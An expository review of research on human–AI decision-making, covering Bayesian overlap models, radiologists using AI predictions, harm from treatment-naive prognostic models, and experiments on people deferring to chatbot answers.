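Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a general theory around the same error. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, they prove that

benefit of assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty.

The marginal value is how much a perfect reasoner would gain by adding the AI's output to what the person already knows. The penalty is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of the perfect reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

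An AI's marginal value to a doctor can differ greatly from its accuracy. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may never justify treatment. If their errors are independent, a flag from both means an 83% chance, so an AI that is nearly useless alone is very valuable to this doctor. But a highly accurate AI adds almost nothing for an expert who has already extracted the same evidence from the same image.

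Amin and colleagues model the situations in between by treating the evidence about a case as many small, equally informative cues. The doctor and the AI each have some of these cues. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has. The doctor in the model knows how accurate the AI is but treats all of its cues as new.

The more cues a source has, the higher its precision, which is the inverse of the variance of its error. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the doctor's and τ_A the AI's, and T is their sum, then the assisted doctor's expected squared error is

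1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the error if the sources were independent. The second is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because shared cues add no information and partly because the doctor counts them twice. The table applies the formula with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1 and an overlap of 60%. Lower numbers are better.

| AI's precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Perfect reasoner with both |
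|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

With the weak AI in the first row, the marginal value is 0.500 − 0.492 = 0.008 and the penalty is 0.504 − 0.492 = 0.012, so seeing the AI's output makes the doctor slightly worse off. When the AI is as precise as the doctor, the assisted doctor does better than either alone, which is called complementarity. With the strongest AI, the assisted doctor still does better than the unassisted doctor but worse than the AI alone.

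This sequence is typical of intermediate overlap. When overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, and the assisted doctor does best until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. When overlap is very high, above 75% with these numbers, the assisted doctor is never the best choice, and the best policy is to use either the doctor or the AI alone, whichever is more precise. At 85% overlap and equal precision, for example, the assisted doctor's error is 0.522, compared with 0.500 for either alone.

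Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice at any level of overlap if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The second condition matters because, as the last column of the table shows, a perfect reasoner with both sources still does slightly better than the strongest AI alone.

The theory shows how accurate information can harm an expert, but it cannot yet predict how much harm to expect in radiology. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the expert's to future work. CheXpert and the radiologist use the same film, but they may not share every cue, because the radiologist may miss features that the software detects. The doctor in the theory also gives the AI much more weight than the radiologists did.

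### Sending each case to one reader

If assisted radiologists waste the AI's information, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide them for airspace opacity. The AI reads every film first, and its prediction determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, roughly what the experiment paid, and the cost of the AI's at zero.

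If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the best policy sends more cases to radiologists, up to 51% of the total, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI alone is even more accurate and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without it. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, the same calculation would assign many more cases to a radiologist with the AI.

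Agarwal and colleagues conclude from this that, unless the errors can be corrected, cases should usually go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. That follows from the three options they compared. In a fourth option, a radiologist could record a probability without seeing the AI's, and a formula could then combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best combination would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone is more accurate than 78% of them. They leave this for later study because radiologists might change their answers once they knew that a formula would adjust them. Their findings therefore give more reason to avoid showing predictions to radiologists than to avoid using both sources.

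Dividing the cases could also change how people read them, though the experiment did not test this. A radiologist who knows she receives only the films the AI was unsure about has learned something about its prediction without seeing it.

The number of cases that should go to the AI alone also depends on how well it performs compared with radiologists. Its advantage over most of them disappeared when performance was judged against the other participants' opinions.

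### Which radiologists benefit

The policy is the same for every radiologist. A hospital that could identify the radiologists who use predictions well could show predictions only to them. In the experiment, 48% of radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. That figure alone is weak evidence of real differences between radiologists, because about half would improve by chance even if the AI affected nobody's accuracy. But the weights b and d still vary between radiologists after correcting for sampling noise, so some of the differences are probably real.

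Radiologists who count the same evidence twice are hard to identify from their professional background. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 radiologists from the same project across 15 diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI assistance.

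How well radiologists know their own accuracy may be a better guide to who gains from the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, measured the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy for all 227 participants. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from the AI. An earlier experiment in which online volunteers classified images found the same pattern. This makes sense, since a doctor has to know when her own reading is unreliable to know when to defer.

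A hospital could measure this gap with a set of test cases before deciding who sees predictions, and Martin's result might help it choose whom to assist. But the gap did not vary at random, as with trust in the earlier hospital example, so the result does not show that better self-knowledge would make anyone else benefit.

### Whether training could correct the errors

About 60% of the radiologists in the experiment had used AI in radiology before. Agarwal and colleagues introduced the participants to CheXpert by showing them how accurate it was for each condition, along with 50 example films and its predictions for them. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Among the radiologists who took part in four sessions, the effect of the predictions on accuracy did not differ detectably between sessions, despite the added practice.

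Neither the examples nor the repetition taught radiologists how much the AI's mistakes overlap with their own. To learn this, a radiologist would have to commit to a reading, then see the AI's prediction, and then learn the correct answer, over many cases. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this kind of training, so their results do not show that radiologists' errors in using the AI are permanent.

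Training that only builds trust in the AI seems unlikely to work. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a report on another experiment with AI recommendations, suggests that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. But giving the AI more weight did not make radiologists more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues offered some randomly chosen participants a chance to win $120 for accurate answers. Seeing the predictions moved these participants about 5 points closer to the AI, compared with 3 points for those without the offer, but it improved neither group's accuracy. The difference in movement could be chance, because a joint test of all the bonus's possible effects was not significant, but it is what we would expect from correlation neglect.

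Amin and colleagues suggest changing the software as well as doctors' behaviour. Developers could train an AI to predict what doctors tend to miss, instead of repeating the whole diagnosis. The AI's evidence would then overlap less with the doctor's, so a doctor who treated its output as new evidence would more often be right.

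## A doctor who reasons correctly from a prognosis and chooses wrongly

The radiologists went wrong partly because they treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. But *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to show that an accurate prediction can harm a patient even when the doctor reasons correctly.

They begin with a cancer patient for whom a model predicts two months of survival. The doctor must choose between heavy treatment and palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the disease. The same prediction can support either choice, depending on how the patients in the model's training data were treated. If they received little treatment, two months is roughly how long people live when the disease runs its course, so heavy treatment may help. If they received heavy treatment, they lived only two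 months despite it, so palliative care may be better.

This problem arises because a prognosis concerns a future that the doctor's decision will change. It did not arise with the chest X-rays, where a lung condition was present or absent before the radiologist decided anything.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting what an action would change

A treatment-naive model predicts an outcome from a patient's characteristics without taking treatment into account. If Y is the outcome and X the patient's characteristics, it estimates

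E[Y | X = x],

the average outcome among past patients with characteristics x under whatever treatment they happened to get. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs a different quantity,

E[Y | X = x, do(A = a)],

the average outcome if someone gave treatment a to every patient of this kind. The "do" marks the difference between setting a treatment and observing who received it. The effect of choosing one treatment over another is the difference between two such averages, and a treatment-naive model estimates neither of them.

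*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among patients admitted to hospital with pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The model classed patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care and most had recovered. Sending them home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

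Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not by itself solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues use a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, built from the records of over 400,000 people, to estimate the five-year risk of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Her estimated risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% if they change only the medication entry to "no". Stopping the medication would not make her safer. The estimate probably falls because doctors prescribe the medication to people who already have a higher risk for reasons the model leaves out.

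Using only patients who had the treatment does not help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prediction studies on ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

The difference between predicted outcomes and effects also matters outside medicine. In a field experiment on reminders to renew student financial aid, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) found that targeting the students least likely to renew did significantly worse than targeting those on whom a reminder was estimated to have the most effect. But *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk still tends to do more good than choosing people at random, and that effects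 are harder to estimate than risks.

### The two steps in the simulation

The simulated doctor has only a treatment-naive prediction, but she knows that it came from past patients. She first considers what the training data must have been like to produce this prediction, and updates her beliefs about how doctors treated those patients and how well the treatment worked. She then uses her new estimate of the treatment's effect to choose a dose.

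Nyberg and colleagues generated the patients from a simple rule:

survival in months = 12 − 0.1 × body weight + dose + a little random noise.

Each unit of the drug adds one month of life. Past doctors gave, on average, 2 units more than an eighth of the patient's body weight. A patient of average weight, 80, would have received about 12 units and lived about 16 months. The prediction model is a linear regression, fitted to 1,000 past patients, that predicts survival from body weight alone.

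The doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units and gives 20 only if she expects the higher dose to add more than five months. It in fact adds ten months, so 20 units is the right choice for every patient. In the basic version, she knows how body weight affects both the usual dose and survival, but she is unsure how much each unit of the drug helps and how many units past doctors added to the usual dose.

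Leaving aside sampling error, she can work out the drug's effect from the prediction:

effect per unit = (predicted survival − survival without treatment) / average past dose.

For a patient of average weight, survival without treatment is 4 months, so past treatment added 16 − 4 = 12 months. The doctor's estimate of the effect per unit depends on how many units she thinks produced those 12 months. The table applies the formula to doctors who see the same 16-month prediction but are each certain of a different past dose.

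| Past dose the doctor believes in | Expected gain from 20 units over 10 | Dose she chooses | Patient's expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 20 | 24 months |
| 12 (correct) | 10 months | 20 | 24 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 20 | 24 months |
| 30 | 4 months | 10 | 14 months |

Nyberg and colleagues use the beliefs in the first and last rows to reproduce their opening example, and the doctors in their simulation also choose opposite doses. The doctor in the last row thinks 30 units produced the effect that actually came from 12, and concludes that the drug is too weak to be worth a higher dose.

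### Measuring the effect of the prediction

To say whether the prediction helped, Nyberg and colleagues compare the expected outcomes of the doctor's two potential decisions, here the doses D(1) with the prediction and D(0) without it. For a patient with characteristics x, the effect of decision support is

E[Y | X = x, do(A = D(1))] − E[Y | X = x, do(A = D(0))].

They can calculate both terms because they wrote the rule for survival themselves.

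Suppose the doctor in the last row started with the correct belief that each unit adds about one month. Without the prediction she would have chosen 20 units, and the patient could have expected to live 24 months. With the prediction she chooses 10 units and the patient can expect to live 14 months, so the effect of the support is −10 months.

The same prediction helps a doctor whose only false belief is about the drug. If she thinks each unit adds 0.3 months, she expects the higher dose to add three months and gives 10 units. If she also knows that past patients received about 12 units, she can work out from the prediction that each unit adds about a month. She then gives 20 units, and the patient gains ten months.

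Nyberg and colleagues found both patterns in simulations that varied the doctor's beliefs one at a time. They ran 50 simulations for each starting belief, each with new training data and a new patient. When the doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect, the prediction moved her estimate of that effect closer to the truth, and outcomes improved. When she was wrong only about past doses, the prediction moved her correct estimate of the effect away from the truth, and for some starting beliefs patients did worse than without the prediction.

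False beliefs about untreated survival could also mislead her, but only if they were extreme. By the formula above, she would have to overestimate it by more than six months to choose the wrong dose for the average patient. Her beliefs about the body weight of past patients made no difference as long as the regression had the right form. When Nyberg and colleagues removed the regression's intercept, so that it no longer fitted the data properly, even moderate errors about body weight could lead to harm. The overall pattern stayed the same when they gave patients between 2 and 32 characteristics instead of one.

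### Why a more accurate model would not help

Improving the model need not help, as Nyberg and colleagues prove with a small example. Treatment in the example can be above or below zero, which we can read as more or less than a standard amount. In one hospital, patients receive on average 1 unit more than standard, and each additional unit improves the outcome by 1. In another, they receive on average 1 unit less, and each additional unit worsens the outcome by 1. Past treatment therefore raised the average outcome by 1 in both hospitals, and the two produce the same pattern of characteristics and outcomes. A perfect treatment-naive model would make identical predictions in both, although more treatment helps in one and harms in the other.

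Suppose a doctor in the first hospital correctly expects treatment to help, but is certain that past patients received less than the standard amount. The model predicts an outcome of 2 for her patient, which is better than the 1 she would expect from the standard amount. She concludes that giving less must have helped and decides against the extra unit, which lowers the patient's expected outcome from 2 to 1.

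If the hospital told her the true average, she would correctly decide to give the extra unit. This would prevent the harm, but she would be no better off than without the prediction, since she already intended to give the extra unit.

### What the harm does and does not prove

The doctor is rational in the sense that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but the beliefs she started with may still be false. So if a hospital's patients do worse after it introduces a prediction model, the hospital can't conclude that its doctors suffer from automation bias or reason badly in some other way. If the cause is a false belief about past treatment, teaching the doctors to reason better will not correct it, but telling them how past patients were treated might.

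Judging the model by its accuracy could hide the harm. In the simulation, the model predicts that the average patient will live 16 months. If a doctor wrongly gives 10 units, that patient lives about 14 months, close to the prediction. If the doctor rightly gives 20, the patient lives about 24 months, and the prediction looks badly wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) makes the same point more generally, and its numerical experiments produce such harm without assuming that treatments have extreme effects or work better for some patients than for others. An earlier commentary, *From algorithms to action* (2022), warns that testing a treatment-naive model on new patients will not reveal the danger if doctors still treat those patients as they did before.

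The closer the decision is, the smaller the mistake needed to make the doctor choose wrongly. In the table, she chooses the lower dose only if she believes that past patients received more than 24 units on average, twice the true figure. But if she required a gain of eight months before giving the higher dose, believing that the average was over 15 units would be enough.

How much the doctor knows about the drug from other sources also matters. The simulated doctor starts out so unsure that she sees about a one in six chance that it shortens life. An oncologist who knows the drug's effect from large trials would have less reason to change her mind about it. If a prediction surprised her, she could conclude instead that past doses differed from what she had assumed. Nyberg and colleagues' doctor also considers both explanations, and the less effective she thinks the drug is, the higher she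 thinks past doses were. The danger is greatest when a doctor knows little about a treatment but is confident about how others used it.

The simulation assumes linear relationships, normally distributed quantities and a drug that works equally well for everyone, and the doctor learns from only one prediction. It shows that one false belief can make a prediction harmful, but not how often this happens. Nyberg and colleagues also did not test whether real doctors draw conclusions about a drug from a patient's prognosis. Some may treat a prediction of two months as a reason to give up, or to try harder, without asking where it came from.

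### What doctors know about past treatment

Doctors often have to guess how the patients in a model's training data were treated. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) notes that for many clinical models it is unclear whether the predicted risk is the risk without treatment, the risk under standard treatment or something else. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 articles on models of cardiovascular risk, published up to mid-2013. Of these, 30% did not mention treatment, and only three articles reported changes in medication during the study. The share that mentioned treatment rose from 56% of articles published up to 2008 to 83% of those published afterwards, but these figures include articles that gave very little detail.

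There is much less evidence about what doctors believe. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom it excluded, mainly to judge whether their own patient resembled those in the data. The topics that Mingels and colleagues list do not include how those patients had been treated. This may mean clinicians don't think of it, but the interviewers did not ask about it specifically, and eight clinicians are too few to represent a profession.

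Other evidence is indirect. In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, 22 of 25 respondents had no formal training in AI. Clinicians interviewed for *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* discussed a real model that predicts whether patients with advanced cancer will die within six months. They warned against relying on it too much and wanted to interpret its predictions using their own expertise. That is sensible advice against automation bias, but it would not protect the simulated doctor, because her mistake comes from the knowledge she uses to interpret the prediction.

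Developers could spare doctors the guesswork by predicting the outcome under each treatment separately, as van Geloven and colleagues recommend. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied such models to the records of 4 million people in the UK to estimate their risk with and without preventive treatments such as blood pressure medication. But these estimates need either randomised trials, which are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, or assumptions about why doctors treated some past patients and not others.

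For hospitals that keep using treatment-naive models, Nyberg and colleagues propose asking doctors what they believe about past treatment before introducing a model, simulating the decisions that would follow, and correcting the beliefs that lead to harm. The doctors' answers alone would supply some of the missing evidence. The simulated decisions would be less reliable, because the simulation assumes that doctors update their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, which the radiologists did not do.

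## People solving reasoning problems with a chatbot

The radiologists and the simulated doctor had to interpret a prediction before they could use it. A chatbot can supply a complete answer, and a person who accepts it may never work through the problem. In the January 2026 preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested how often this happens. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where each trial was one person's attempt at one question.

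### A chatbot with planned mistakes

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people look past a tempting first answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Shaw and Nave used reworded questions because many people have already seen the originals.

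Some participants had a ChatGPT window beside each question. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, 121 people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Another 238 people had access to one. They answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right, about 25 percentage points more than the group without it, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

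### Having access and choosing to ask

The accuracy figures cover every question for which the chatbot was available, whether or not the participant opened it. Shaw and Nave assigned access at random, so these figures show the effect of having access. The follow rates cover only the questions on which participants chose to ask the chatbot, and people may ask more often when they are stuck or trust chatbots.

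The follow rate of 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of the participants who followed its wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to give without help, and participants without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong.

We can estimate the effect on the people who asked if we assume that an unopened chat window changes nobody's answer. This is plausible because participants in the second experiment who opened the chat once or never were about as accurate as people without it. The whole loss of 14.3 points then comes from the 52.8% of questions on which participants opened the chat and got a wrong answer, so the loss on those questions was 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points when the chatbot was right. For every hundred times that someone asked and received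 a wrong answer, about 80 ended with that answer, but the chatbot reduced the number of correct answers by only about 27.

Shaw and Nave also report that accuracy depended more on the chatbot's quality among people who used it more, but participants chose how much to use it. In the second experiment, frequent users reported more trust in AI and less enjoyment of effortful thinking than the others, and either trait could lead someone both to consult the chatbot more often and to accept more of what it said.

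### Surrender and offloading

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, artificial reasoning that takes place outside the brain. They describe it as automated, based on data and responsive to its user, and argue that it can supplement or replace the other two.

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using AI. In cognitive offloading, a person strategically delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it, as she might with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, she adopts the AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. They consider surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors in using automated aids. They also accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better than the person.

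The accuracy results do not show that psychology needs a third system. Anyone who sometimes takes advice will do better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong, whoever gives it. The experiments had no group that received the same answers from a person, so they cannot show whether people treat a chatbot differently from a human adviser.

Evidence for surrender in particular has to come from how people handled the chatbot's wrong answers. When a participant opened the chat and received a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave classed the trial as surrender if the participant gave that answer, and as offloading if the participant rejected it and answered correctly. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these trials were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

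These categories are based only on participants' answers, not on how they reached them. A participant who works through the problem carefully, makes the usual mistake and then finds that the chatbot agrees counts as having surrendered. A participant who distrusts chatbots and rejects the chatbot's answer without reading it counts as having offloaded, provided their own answer is right.

People's accuracy without the chatbot gives a rough idea of how much they failed to check its answers. The estimates above imply that those who consulted it in the first experiment would have got about 46% of the questions right on their own. If they had solved every problem themselves and kept their own answer whenever the chatbot disagreed, they would have rejected at least 46% of its wrong answers, but they rejected only 20.2%. Making the same mistakes as the chatbot therefore cannot explain every case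 in which they followed its wrong answers.

Some participants probably never worked out an answer themselves, which would be the weak form of automation bias. Others may have worked out the right answer and then deferred to the chatbot, which would be the strong form. Trust could produce either, because someone who expects a source to be right has less reason to check it and more reason to defer to it. Participants had no obvious reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time.

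### What a check is worth

Suppose a chatbot is right with probability p, a check catches a wrong answer with probability q, and a right answer is worth V. A check helps only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals it, so checking pays when

(1 − p) × q × V > cost of checking.

If q is 0.6 and V is 1, the benefit of checking is 0.30 when the chatbot is right half the time and 0.03 when it is right 95% of the time. Someone for whom the effort of checking outweighs any benefit below 0.10 should check the first chatbot's answers and accept the second's. If she believes the first chatbot is as accurate as the second, she will skip checks that were worth making, though her decision is sensible given that belief.

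The formula assumes that checking never does harm. If a check also leads people to replace a right answer with a wrong one, with probability r, the benefit becomes

[(1 − p) × q − p × r] × V.

With r at 0.05, checking the first chatbot still raises accuracy by 0.275. Checking the second now lowers accuracy by 0.0175, so it would not be worthwhile even if it took no effort.

This is a real possibility for the participants in the first experiment, who rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. Even if they had corrected every wrong answer they rejected, these rejection rates would give better results than accepting everything only if the chatbot was right less than about 73% of the time. The participants did better by rejecting some answers because this chatbot was wrong so often.

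### Time pressure, money and feedback

The formula suggests that people will check more if a right answer is worth more to them or if they see that the chatbot makes mistakes. Shaw and Nave combined the two in their third experiment, with 450 people. About half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

Participants given money and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they became more selective rather than simply more suspicious of it. But they also did much better than the control group on the one question that each participant answered without the chatbot.

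| | Control group | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% correct | 64.2% correct |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% correct | 81.0% correct |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% correct | 45.5% correct |

Money and feedback made people better at the questions but did little to reduce how much their accuracy depended on the chatbot's. The gap in accuracy between having a right chatbot and a wrong one only fell from 38 points to 36. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 in the group given money and feedback.

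Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should have weakened deference if participants deferred only because they thought the chatbot was accurate, so they take the deference that remained as evidence of surrender. But each participant could consult the chatbot on only six questions, which gave feedback little chance to overturn a good opinion formed over months of ordinary use. Leaving the lottery aside, a check that catches 60% of errors was worth 6 cents to someone who believed the chatbot was right half the time, and 0.6 cents to someone who believed it was right 95% of the time. Learning about the chatbot's mistakes could therefore matter more than the payment. Participants received both feedback and payment or neither, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

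In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Participants opened the chatbot no more often with the time limit (49.9% of questions) than without it (53.9%).

In the combined data from Shaw and Nave's three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when the chatbot was right. Correct answers from the chatbot helped people with or without time pressure, but did not reduce the effect of the pressure. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that an accurate chatbot protects people from the effects of time pressure. When the chatbot was right, people who used it at least twice did answer 71.3% of the questions correctly under pressure.

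### When a machine makes people think harder

In the formula above, a person either checks fully or doesn't check at all. In the economic theory of rational inattention, people choose how much to learn, and removing more uncertainty takes more mental effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use this theory in *Human and Machine* to study how a machine's input changes the effort people make.

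Their decision-maker has to choose yes or no. We can think of her as a doctor deciding whether a patient has a disease. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. She starts with a probability μ that the answer is yes, and thinking costs her λ times the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The parameter λ is higher when she is rushed or distracted. As Boyacı and colleagues prove, she makes no effort at all if μ is below

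1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

or above one minus that number. If μ lies between these limits, she investigates until her belief reaches one of them. With λ at 0.455, the limits are 10% and 90%. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 5% sends the patient home without further thought, while one who puts it at 50% investigates until she is 90% sure either way.

The machine in the model gives accurate but incomplete information that takes no effort to read. A negative result rules the disease out, and a positive result makes it more likely without proving it. If 5% of patients are ill and the machine gives a positive result for 10% of patients, including everyone who is ill, a positive result raises the probability of illness from 5% to 50%.

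Before the hospital bought the machine, the rushed doctor with limits of 10% and 90% investigated nobody and missed all five ill patients in every hundred. Now she has ten ambiguous patients in every hundred to investigate. On average she misses 0.5 ill patients and wrongly diagnoses 0.5 healthy ones, so her errors fall from five to one. But she works harder, and she had made no false diagnoses before.

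An unhurried doctor (λ = 0.257, limits of 2% and 98%) was already investigating every patient. With the machine, she no longer investigates the ninety patients it rules out. The table shows each doctor's average effort per patient, as a fraction of the value of a right decision.

| | Rushed doctor | Unhurried doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Without the machine | 0 | 0.026 |
| With the machine | 0.017 | 0.015 |

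The rushed doctor puts in more effort with the machine because it makes her uncertain about patients she would otherwise have dismissed. Boyacı and colleagues find more generally that machine input increases effort when people are most constrained, such as by time pressure or multitasking. They also prove that in their model machine input never lowers average accuracy.

A machine's result can also end the investigation. If it raises the probability from 50% to 95%, a doctor whose upper limit is 90% says yes and stops thinking. A chatbot's answer would have the same effect if she expected the chatbot to be right 95% of the time. To an observer, this looks like cognitive surrender, even though she has correctly weighed the effort of thinking further.

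The guarantee about accuracy does not apply to the chatbot experiments, because the model has a machine that always reports its results correctly and a user who knows exactly what each result means. Shaw and Nave's participants received complete answers, half of them false, and could only guess how accurate the chatbot was.

### Keeping one's own answer

Another model concerns people who already have an answer. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) use a rule that they credit to Mahmood and colleagues. A person keeps her own answer if her confidence in it is at least some threshold, and otherwise takes the AI's. If her confidence matched her chance of being right, the best threshold for a yes-or-no question would be the AI's accuracy.

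In their experiment, 121 people read short summaries of calls between company managers and analysts, and predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's prediction. This order may itself encourage people to keep their first view. When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its prediction in 42% of cases where their confidence was below the median and in 23% of cases where it was above.

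The direction fits the rule, but no single threshold can produce these figures. If the threshold were at or below the median confidence, the more confident half would never have switched, and if it were above the median, the less confident half would always have switched. The threshold must therefore vary between people or between cases, or something besides confidence must affect the choice.

The experiment also varied the AI's stated accuracy. Participants with above-median confidence switched in 16% of disagreements when the stated accuracy was 51%, and in 30% when it was 80%. Less confident participants switched in 40% and 45% of disagreements, which is not a significant difference. This suggests that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy affect how readily they follow it, at least when they are confident in their own view.

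Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that controlling people's confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. They base this on how often people accept the AI's correct predictions, not on how often people are right overall. Less confident participants accepted 41.2% of the correct predictions and more confident participants accepted 27.9%, a relative difference of 48%. But the less confident also accepted 43.2% of the wrong predictions, compared with 20.9% for the more confident. Making everyone less confident would therefore lead people to accept more of the AI's mistakes as well as more of its correct answers. Using confidence to increase acceptance of only the correct answers would require knowing which predictions were wrong, and anyone who knew that could correct them directly.

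### Confidence and saying "I don't know"

A chatbot can also change people's confidence, which may affect whether they keep or abandon an answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with access to a chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without. Their accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect chatbot answers, was only about five points higher. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question. More confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct, but confidence did not differ significantly between questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong.

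In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (July 2026) reported five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer, which nobody in the experiments above could do. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

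The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, as 1b, with reminders about the money | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
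| 4, AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the fourth experiment, everyone in the AI groups saw the chatbot's advice without having to ask for it. The effect was just as large, so it does not depend on who chooses to consult a chatbot.

Without money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI advice. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Shaw and Nave found a far smaller increase, perhaps because the tempting answer to a reasoning puzzle already feels right, whereas people realise that they cannot remember a detail from a film.

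Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. In the second experiment, participants with access to AI asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without incentives, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. But people still answered far too often. A wrong answer lost as much money as a right one earned, and declining cost nothing, so answering paid off on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants without AI answered 33% of the questions correctly and 46% wrongly, losing an average of about 1.3 cents per question. Those with AI answered 17% correctly and 81% wrongly, losing about 6.4 cents per question.

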